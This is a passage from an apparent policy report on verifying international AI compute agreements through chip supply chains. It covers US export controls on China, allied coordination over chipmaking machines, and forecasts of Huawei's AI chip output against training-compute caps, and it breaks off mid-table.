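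Restricting China's chipmaking can conflict with monitoring it, and the servicing of chipmaking machines shows this most clearly. Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs* reports that American rules of October 2022 forced Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines. Their Dutch and Japanese competitors had to remove only staff with American passports. The Dutch and Japanese companies argue that if their remaining engineers left, local engineers trained on the same machines would quickly replace them. The companies would then no longer see how Chinese fabs use the equipment or how fast China's chipmaking is improving.

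The toolmakers also earn money from servicing, so they have an interest in this argument. Still, an engineer who repairs a machine plausibly learns which line it serves and how heavily the fab uses it. But the same engineer also helps the fab make more chips. Rhodium Group worries that foreign support helps SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to improve, and cites a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised the yield of its line for Huawei's AI chips from 20% to 40% in a year. What engineers learn currently goes to their employers, not to a verification body.

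Even a rule meant to make buyers easier to check can drive them to other suppliers. In January 2025 the United States barred foreign foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, from making advanced chips for Chinese designers unless strict checks showed each chip was below a performance limit. According to Rhodium Group, the rule immediately made the foundries less willing to take Chinese customers, who would have to rely increasingly on Chinese fabs. The United States had good reason to require checks, because TSMC had failed to recognise that Huawei was behind an earlier order. But when a designer moves from TSMC to SMIC, a Chinese foundry, TSMC no longer has a record of the designer's new orders.

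Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) offers a precedent from the satellite industry. The former congressman who wrote it voted in 1998 to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free", after the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations. He expects chip buyers to do the same. The article opposes new controls on a large American industry, and the comparison makes its case look stronger than it is, because building a satellite without American components is much easier than building an advanced fab without Dutch, Japanese or American machines. Still, the precedent suggests that a buyer may leave slowly and incompletely but be hard to win back.

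Buyers may also stockpile before a supplier refuses them. News of possible American limits on high-bandwidth memory appeared six months before the limits did, which gave Huawei time to build its stockpile. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. Goods bought in a rush before controls begin are the least likely to carry tracking devices or contractual conditions.

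Some observation is still possible after a refusal. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in models published by Chinese developers. The patterns suggested that the models had been trained on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China. This is evidence of past diversion, but the method works only on published models, and a covert project would keep its model secret.

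A supplier can combine the two powers by selling only to buyers who accept observation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that reliable checks on how exported chips are used could replace bans on whole countries, letting companies sell more while governments still block military uses. Nuclear suppliers already trade on similar terms. Harack and colleagues note that international safeguards helped civil nuclear trade by assuring sellers that buyers would not divert material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would accept tracking and everyone else would have restricted access to the best chips.

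Making chip sales conditional on compliance works only if the buyer believes that compliance will keep the chips coming and that a breach will stop them. Both beliefs depend on the sellers behaving predictably.

### American policy on selling to China

The United States has changed its policy on selling AI chips to China and other countries several times since 2022. The dates below come from Rhodium Group, *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire), *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) and *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express).

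| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bans exports to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, or better |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which extends licensing to most of the world |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers |
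| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review applications for the H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 and its other licensed chips to China, without giving a reason |

The January 2026 licences capped sales to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers, required buyers to follow export compliance procedures, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. Financial Express also mentions a 25% tariff on eligible chips imported on their way to China. Testing the chips in one country gives a registrar a good opportunity to record their identities, but the only tests Financial Express mentions are for performance and security.

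The payments made the policy harder to interpret. According to CBS News, Nvidia's chief executive had agreed to give the American government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chips sold in China. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) adds that Trump later tied approval of the H200 to a 25% fee. A Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that access depended on what Washington could charge as well as on the buyer's conduct.

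American officials said in July 2026 that shipments of approved chips to China had been trivial. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter ending on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, and announced on 17 November that it had stopped. If all of those chips were H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, there would be 80,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in about a year.

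China has been inconsistent too. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, but China's government restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had still obtained about 10,000 of the chips each, enough for each company to exceed a cap of 10²⁵ operations within a month.

The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain exports, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued publicly about the bill with David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser,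 who endorsed a complaint that it would limit the president's authority.

The later version goes further and, according to Eastland, aims to stop sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and to prevent Chinese companies from using such chips in foreign data centres. The Korea Times reported in November that the White House had contributed the provisions on foreign data centres but had not endorsed the bill. Eastland's sources said congressional leaders had cleared it and the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

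The Act would make American policy steadier in one respect, because a later president would find it harder to loosen the controls. That might worry Chinese negotiators more than it reassured them, because a president who offered advanced chips in return for inspections might need Congress's cooperation under the Act to deliver the chips.

### Whether the suppliers act together

The United States can stop Nvidia's exports by itself, but it needs help from the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking machines from China. The MATCH Act is meant to secure that help. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls on DUV machines with American ones, and if they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The United States claims legal authority to do this when foreign products depend on American technology.

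The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable" in November 2026. ASML earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025 and expects about 20% in 2026. Its finance chief warned that a complete ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14 to 15%, or €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion at the 2025 level. Dutch officials also wonder why they should restrict older machines while American companies sell AI chips to China. They prefer to decide on licences case by case.

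More than 300 ASML systems operate in China, and IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance the yields of Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months. Restricting servicing would therefore put more pressure on China than restricting new sales, since Chinese companies have already stockpiled machines. Congress has softened the bill's servicing rules, so companies will need American permission to service restricted machines but will not face an outright ban.

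The change could help verification, perhaps more than its sponsors intended. A licence to service a machine could require the engineer to report its location and condition. Supplier states would then have someone regularly inside the fab and could still threaten to withdraw service. However, published accounts of the bill describe no such requirement, and a Chinese fab might refuse to admit an engineer who had to report to the US government.

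Blocking tool sales and counting chips require different agreements between governments. The Netherlands can block sales of EUV machines alone because ASML is the only maker. American, Dutch and Japanese companies compete to sell most other tools, so one willing seller can undo the others' refusal. Counting chips requires companies to share records, including TSMC's records on logic dies and records on memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. American pressure can force a Dutch company to give up a sale, but it is a poor way to persuade a government to hand over confidential customer information year after year. According to Chatham House, shifts in US policy have already made planning harder for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

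Companies follow their own interests, which do not always match their governments'. Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill of his that would have given American buyers first claim on its chips. The Senate passed that bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the defence bill after White House opposition. In late 2026, while Congress was questioning its compliance, Nvidia accepted compulsory tracking for some customers and signalled that it might support limits on exports. It could reverse its position when the pressure eases. Nvidia also had relatively little to lose, since licensed sales to China made up only 2% of its revenue, whereas ASML would give up much more.

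### China's leverage

Supplier states also depend on China, which dominates production of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets, electric vehicles and some advanced weapons. China began requiring export licences for some rare earths in April 2025 and announced much wider controls that October. It suspended the wider controls for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The News International's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

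China has shown that it will respond to American measures with export controls. After the Pentagon added Chinese companies to a blacklist, Beijing put export controls on ten American firms on 22 June 2026, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response*). In November, days before another meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the American rule on renting chips (Tom's Hardware, *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*).

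*The rare-earth game*, an opinion article in The Business Times, doubts that China will impose a full embargo on rare earths. When China cut exports sharply in 2010, prices soared, but they eventually fell back as customers redesigned their products and found other sources. The article concludes that an embargo can be used only once, so threatening one is worth more than imposing it. The same is largely true of refusing to sell chips. The United States has already carried out much of that threat, and China has had since 2022 to adapt.

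This leverage could weaken enforcement after suppliers detect a breach. A treaty might require suppliers to cut off a state caught hiding chips. If China could respond by stopping rare-earth exports, the supplier states might hesitate to impose that penalty, and those whose industries had the smallest rare-earth stocks would probably hesitate first. The suppliers' records would still be accurate, but the expected penalty for cheating would be smaller.

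### How much the chips are worth to China

The case for keeping the controls also implies that suppliers have a great deal to bargain with. After the H200 announcement in December 2025, McGuire compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute. He found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Even on assumptions generous to Huawei, he projected that its total computing power would fall to 2% of Nvidia's by then.

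McGuire estimates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. He wants the United States to withhold them because he sees computing power as the only clear American advantage in AI. Chinese officials had refused the weaker H20, but McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better.

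Later events cast some doubt on that reading. The United States did offer a better chip, the H200, and Beijing still held up hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong. Officials may have been holding out for Blackwell chips. They may also have decided that protecting Chinese chipmakers was worth several years of slower progress.

Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that export controls are a weak bargaining tool because chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. It says that smugglers get around the rules, developers are doing more with less computing power, and much of AI's economic value comes from widespread use of smaller models. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals' models. Chatham House would keep the controls but add limits on training runs, checks on who uses AI through the cloud, and restrictions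 on what users can ask of powerful models.

Both sides cite DeepSeek as evidence. McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly described access to computing power as its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. A company can be very efficient and still want more chips, but DeepSeek's statements undermine any claim that efficiency has made chips unimportant. Chatham House's proposed limit on training runs would itself require someone to establish how much computing power each developer has.

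Trading advanced chips for inspections would be difficult under either view. If McGuire is right, China might accept intrusive inspections to get the chips, but the United States would give up its main advantage by supplying them. The United States would lose less if Chatham House is right, but China would also have less reason to admit inspectors. A deal is most likely if the truth lies between these views, or if both governments fear an AI catastrophe enough to value the inspections themselves.

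Even a government willing to sell would need to track chips very accurately. If suppliers lost track of 1% of three million H200s, 30,000 would be missing, three times as many as it would take to exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

### What China would learn

China's strongest objection to supplier-based verification is that it would be one-sided. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. American and allied companies also hold most of the sales records, which the United States could use to check China. China has no comparable access to information about American chips. Harack and colleagues note that some treaties require every state to act as both Prover and Verifier, but supplier-based verification, as the United States now practises it, makes China only a Prover.

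Chinese inspectors would also have more chips to check than American inspectors would. If 10,000 were missing from American companies' 14 million H100-equivalents, Chinese inspectors would need about 4,200 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If 10,000 were missing from the 1.78 million in China, American inspectors would need about 530, roughly an eighth as many. This comparison treats each H100-equivalent as one chip and doesn't account for the chips American companies keep abroad.

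An American negotiator could reply that American openness already gives China much of the information that suppliers give the United States. This is a fair point about commercial data centres, but a much weaker one about a secret government cluster, which might get its chips through a classified contract. Supplier records would be most useful to China in that case, but Washington would also have the most reason to withhold them.

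Chinese officials also distrust the tracking technology. TRT World reported in December 2025 that China's main cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to get into secure systems. Nvidia firmly denied that they could. The location software relies on landmark servers that Nvidia runs, and installation was optional at that stage. Security specialists told TRT World that engineers can build location checks without exposing customers' data.

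The suspicion suits Beijing, which also wants to promote Chinese chips, but foreign experts share part of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with checks built into chips. Nvidia's software was optional at first but has since become compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, so Nvidia's customers have to trust a future American government as well as the current code.

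The same applies to states other than China. Chatham House advises middle-sized states, including those aligned with America, to be careful about relying on AI technology they do not control for their security. A registry run by American companies would require such reliance.

Beijing has responded by ordering technology companies to find alternatives to Nvidia's best products, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (August 2026). Under a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, at least 80% of technology such as AI chips will come from local suppliers. In a June survey, Chinese technology executives expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the following year, up from 30% at the time.

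It is unclear from the survey how much of the change comes from fear of surveillance. Companies had little choice, with Nvidia's newest chips unavailable and the H200 held up at the border. Nvidia's chief executive had also argued that selling chips to China would preserve America's lead. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, suggests that this argument contributed to the change by alerting Beijing to the danger of depending on those chips. If he is right, even a generous offer of chips may drive the buyer away when the seller says the goal is to make the buyer dependent.

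### Sharing the evidence

Letting both sides use the same registry is one way to answer the objection. Members of the proposed Secure Chips Agreement would have a common record of chip transfers, and could also share summary information about data centres and large computing jobs. China could then see how many chips American companies had received. The proposal relies on denying chips to states that stay outside, so it would appeal less to China as China made more of its own chips.

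*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* goes further, proposing that exports to listed countries require a licence from an international authority. This would protect a buyer from sudden changes in one government's policy. But according to the paper, it would be difficult to make this arrangement survive a member's later decision to break it. The fabs would still be on that member's territory, and the authority would have no factories of its own to replace the lost supply.

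Both sides could instead inspect the hardware together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices that intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the work the owner has declared. Because the two governments would vet the devices jointly, neither would have to trust Nvidia's built-in features. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips. To check the chips themselves, inspectors might scan the finished circuit and compare it with the published design, which could reveal an added backdoor. Researchers have not yet made this comparison work for complex chips at scale.

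The same paper warns about mechanisms that can both check compliance and punish breaches, such as a licensing system that can switch off chips. It suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If China were one of those parties, Washington could not disable Chinese data centres alone. But China could veto a penalty for its own breach unless the rules let the other parties outvote it.

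Records also need a custodian. If they stay in California, the American government can read them and perhaps alter them before anyone else looks. An international body could receive copies as companies make the sales, so any later change to the originals would show up as a mismatch. It could give governments only totals and discrepancies, and keep customers' names confidential. Companies would still worry about leaks, and the archive would be an attractive target for intelligence agencies on every side.

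By December 2026 these ideas had reached very different stages.

| Reply | What existed | What was still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared registry | Companies' own sales records and Nvidia's tracking software | A common registry open to both China and the United States |
| Jointly inspected hardware | Security features in current chips, designed by their suppliers | Jointly vetted devices, and a data centre that both sides had checked |
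| International custody | Nuclear safeguards as a model | A body to hold chip records or license chip exports |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* presents the designs for joint verification as promising but warns that engineers have yet to build many of the technologies or test them under attack. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. They would give China more assurance about the United States than the United States would get about China, because employees in an open state have less to fear from speaking out.

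American officials can now learn about Chinese purchases without revealing where American chips are, including those in military and intelligence facilities. A shared registry would either end that advantage or include a large exemption for secret government work, and China would be unlikely to accept an exemption it could not also have.

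## When Chinese chip production becomes large enough to matter

Foreign suppliers have no sales records for the AI chips that China makes itself, so sharing records, however fairly, would not help anyone count those chips. The case for relying on suppliers therefore depends on its last premise, that other sources supply too few chips to support a serious breach. Forecasters disagree about how many chips China can make, and some are also answering different questions.

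### Three meanings of a mature chip industry

China's chip industry could be called mature when it reaches breach capacity, self-sufficiency or parity. Breach capacity means that China's factories make enough AI chips for the government to divert some to a secret project. Self-sufficiency means that they can make AI chips without foreign components or machines. Parity means that their output of computing power matches Nvidia's.

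Verification depends mainly on breach capacity, meaning the ability to produce enough chips to breach the cap on training. The cap determines how many chips that takes, and the number doesn't rise when Nvidia ships more. Self-sufficiency affects how much suppliers can learn about Chinese production, because a legal sale of Korean memory for a Chinese chip leaves a record in South Korea. Parity affects what China would concede in return for foreign chips.

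These conditions can be met many years apart. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 2,400 a day. The chips made in ten hours would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations if run for a month, and those made in four days would exceed 10²⁵. The chips made in 33 days would exceed 10²⁷ if run for a year. Yet Huawei's output is less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, and only 6% at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. A company can therefore be far from parity and still make enough chips for most of the breaches that the draft agreements are meant to prevent.

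### Where Huawei gets its memory

Epoch AI thinks HBM limits Huawei's production more than anything else. It therefore estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips each supply would support, then added up the results. This gave about 1.5 million chips for 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI converted chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds. Huawei's current design, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

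| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, but they supply 43% of the computing power. Most of that memory comes from the stockpile that Huawei is using up. Chips with Chinese HBM supply only 14% of the computing power.

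The table's total is better supported than its rows. Epoch AI notes that the Wall Street Journal also reported 1.5 million, but that was the number Huawei expected to ship, and the 750,000 also comes from a report of Huawei's plans. Nobody outside the company has counted the chips. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It assumed that two Samsung distributors' revenue above the usual level came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte, and that 80% of this memory went to Huawei.

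The largest row also rests on an inference about the 950PR's memory. Huawei gives this memory its own brand name, but it has half the bandwidth of the older 910C's memory. In a photograph said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be ordinary HBM. Epoch AI concludes that it resembles LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory, and that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply it. CXMT already makes LPDDR in quantity. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT announced mass production of a newer generation in September 2026.

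The 950PR would be a poor choice for a secret training run. Huawei designed it for the stage at which a finished model reads a user's prompt, which needs less bandwidth than other work. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, LPDDR is unsuitable for training leading language models with current methods or for running them on a large scale. But even without the 950PR, Huawei would still produce about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, six times as many as a year-long training run would need to exceed the 10²⁷ cap.

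Peak speed overstates the performance of Huawei's other chips as well. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C had 60% of an H100's performance, so a project would need about 1.7 of them to replace each H100, rather than the 1.25 implied by peak speeds. Software is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. These problems give a government further reason to keep its Nvidia chips for the secret site and replace them elsewhere with Ascends. Huawei's output would then support a breach even if the secret site used none of its chips.

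### Output up to 2030

For later years, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM, all for Huawei, and that finishing a chip takes five months from starting the wafer.

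Epoch AI estimates that China will produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate is sensitive to timing. Epoch AI treated SemiAnalysis's numbers as year-end rates and added a five-month delay, which together cut its 2026 figure for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Its estimates would be too high if packaging or logic dies ran short before memory did.

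The 2030 figure is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that by the end of that year China will start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also guesses the specifications of a chip that Huawei has not yet described. Under these assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. One of the published forecasts that Epoch AI cites is for only 1.4 million memory wafers a month. Scaling Huawei's output down in proportion gives about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

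Suppose that the government hides 100,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a year-long breach of the 10²⁷ cap requires.

| Year and memory included | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Share that 100,000 would take |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 11% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 80% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 10% |
| 2030, Chinese HBM only, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | 0.6 to 0.8% |

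The top row's 2026 total is not directly comparable with the 2028 figure, because it includes output that uses foreign HBM or the slower LPDDR-type memory, and the 2028 figure includes neither. This is why Huawei's output seems hardly to grow. Output that uses Chinese HBM grows about eightfold in two years. Actual output in 2028 will probably exceed 1 million, because Huawei is unlikely to give up both of the other memory sources.

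The share of chips that goes missing matters more to an inspector than the total. If 11% of a year's chips disappeared, customers would wait longer and Huawei's accounts might show a gap. A loss of under 1% could easily pass for defective chips or late deliveries.

Smuggled memory could also support a breach on its own. Adding 100,000 H100-equivalents would require about $400 million of smuggled HBM, less than Huawei paid for the wafers it obtained from TSMC in 2024. This figure is scaled down from Epoch AI's calculation that Huawei would have to smuggle over $40 billion of HBM in 2028 to add about 10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that larger scale implausible, and therefore argues that smuggling would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia.

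Parity remains distant throughout. Epoch AI splits the gap between the two companies into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, the factors are 73 and 2.7 in 2026, which multiply to a gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 they are 11 and 9, and the gap is about 100 times. The first factor shrinks because China's memory supply improves quickly, while the second grows because Nvidia's lead in chips widens. Even the optimistic output for 2030 would be only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2028.

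### SMIC's factories

SMIC makes most of Huawei's logic dies now that the TSMC dies are running out. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this estimate conservative. Huawei is also building its own fabs, which might add a lot of capacity.

How many AI chips this yields depends on defects. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

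yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area of die in mm²).

Epoch AI assumes for illustration that SMIC achieves a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone processor. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18% for a 665 mm² die, the size used in the 910C, and about 35% for a 400 mm² die, the size used in the newer 950. This probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. McGuire is more pessimistic about SMIC and sees the 950's lower performance as a possible sign that nearly all the 910Cs contained TSMC dies and that SMIC had made few or no dies for them. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs.

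At a 35% yield, a wafer gives about 50 good dies of the smaller size, and each 950 uses two. The roughly 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would then need about 43,000 wafers a year, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Making the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would take about 8,000 wafers, or roughly four days of that capacity. These figures depend on the assumed yield and leave out packaging losses, but they help explain why Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both consider memory the tighter limit.

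Other analysts think the problem is wafer supply. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. That percentage covers the whole company, much of which makes older chips, so it is weak evidence about the advanced lines.

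The two views can be reconciled, because a shortage that holds back the fifteen companies competing for SMIC's advanced capacity would not necessarily hold back a secret state project. Patel and colleagues explain that phone processors take up much of that capacity because their small dies make better business sense. A designer without political backing may therefore wait a long time for wafers that the government could reassign in a week.

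SMIC's process is improving, but slowly. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown of a phone chip made with N+3, SMIC's newest process. The teardown showed denser circuits than before, but a large efficiency gap remains. Epoch AI estimates that N+3 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density TSMC will achieve on Nvidia's next chips, and expects the ratio to stay about the same until 2030.

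### Chinese high-bandwidth memory

The newest reports on memory are worse for China than Epoch AI's model. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT has sent samples of an advanced type, HBM3E, to several chip designers and plans limited production by the end of the year. Only about 20 to 30% of the output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that it produces anything. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, as the article acknowledges.

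Epoch AI assumed that these two companies would supply the memory for 240,000 chips in 2026. If they supplied none, Huawei's output would fall from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a serious setback for China's self-sufficiency, but it would hardly affect breach capacity.

Chinese HBM production would matter much more in 2028, when Epoch AI's estimate depends wholly on it. CXMT is building a packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, that capacity matches the number Epoch AI uses for the end of 2026. If it is a finished memory stack, the plant could supply memory for only about 90,000 of the 950DT chips a year, since each needs four stacks.

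Huawei also designs HBM, though it has not named the manufacturer. The Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) reports that one design appears in the advance programme of a 2027 engineering conference. Most HBM makers connect the layers of a stack through vertical channels in the silicon. Huawei would instead bond whole wafers together and then join them to a control chip. This requires very precise alignment, which could reduce yield and raise costs. A conference paper on the design may not show how many stacks Huawei can make, which a buyer or an inspector would want to know.

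Epoch AI names EV Group, an Austrian company, as the key maker of machines that bond wafers to each other. Austria is not on the usual list of supplier states, and EV Group's machines are not subject to export controls. The Chinese firm Naura unveiled a related kind of bonding machine in March 2026. Governments that wanted to learn about Chinese HBM from toolmakers' sales would therefore need Austria's help before Chinese machines became good enough to replace EV Group's.

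The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, citing a tight supply of components. The company nevertheless brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, with the 970 to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. These dates don't show how many chips Huawei will make, and its chairman did not explain how the company would increase production.

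According to the same report, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. It equals about 81,000 H100-equivalents, so a single commercial order would provide as much computing power as a year-long breach of the 10²⁷ cap would need.

### Chinese lithography

China already has lithography machines from ASML, so it does not need Chinese-made ones for breach capacity. Patel and colleagues note that the NXT:1980, an older DUV model, can print chips of the kind Huawei uses, and possibly denser ones if somebody subsidises the cost. In 2025 ASML could still sell this model to China, including to some SMIC sites. Chinese-made machines matter for self-sufficiency, and for how China would expand or repair its fabs if foreign companies withdrew.

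The most specific claim about Chinese DUV machines comes from their maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* quotes the company as saying that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines, running over 92% of the time. The newspaper cites no customer who confirms the numbers. The claim is also about "dry" machines, while fabs make advanced chips with immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. So even if the numbers are right, the company has not shown that it can replace the ASML machines that Huawei's chips depend on.

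China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. Two people familiar with the project said that it generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. Former ASML engineers built it by copying ASML's design, using some parts salvaged from older ASML machines. The main difficulty is the mirrors, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

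Press coverage made the 2028 target more ambitious. The Korea Herald described it as a plan to begin mass production by that year, which is much harder than getting the prototype to make working chips. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the newspaper that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to develop a machine for high-volume manufacturing within a decade. He pointed out that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never succeeded with EUV. ASML took 18 years to get from a working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019.

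China knows that the method works and can learn from former ASML employees and ASML parts. Even so, a working chip in 2030 and useful quantities in the mid-2030s seem more plausible than mass production in 2028. Epoch AI likewise expects no Chinese machines of this kind until after 2030.

A later announcement adds little. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* described a device from Langdao Silex with an output of more than 15 watts. The article relies on a report by the market-research firm TrendForce, and the technical claims come from the company, which displayed the device without switching it on. ASML's commercial machines have used sources of about 250 watts since 2018 or 2019, measured after mirrors have collected the light. Langdao has not disclosed where it measured its output. If it measured at the source itself, less would reach the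 wafer. The company expects commercialisation to take three to five years, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

The Shenzhen project also suggests that a chip breakthrough could happen well before outsiders know of it. Recruits worked under false names with matching identity cards, and the prototype, which almost fills a factory floor, ran for most of a year before any newspaper reported it. Mass production is harder to hide than one machine, though, because a fab has to buy materials, hire staff and deliver its chips.

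Huawei also plans to make denser chips with LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits. It intends to use the method in phones from 2026 and in AI chips from 2030. Defects make this difficult for large dies. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800 mm² dies would work. Success would bring China closer to parity, but it would not change the conclusion about breach capacity, because existing chips already provide that capacity.

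### Why the forecasts disagree

Several widely quoted forecasts seem to contradict each other because they count different things.

| Forecast | What it counts | Figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Huawei 910Cs with Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 chips |
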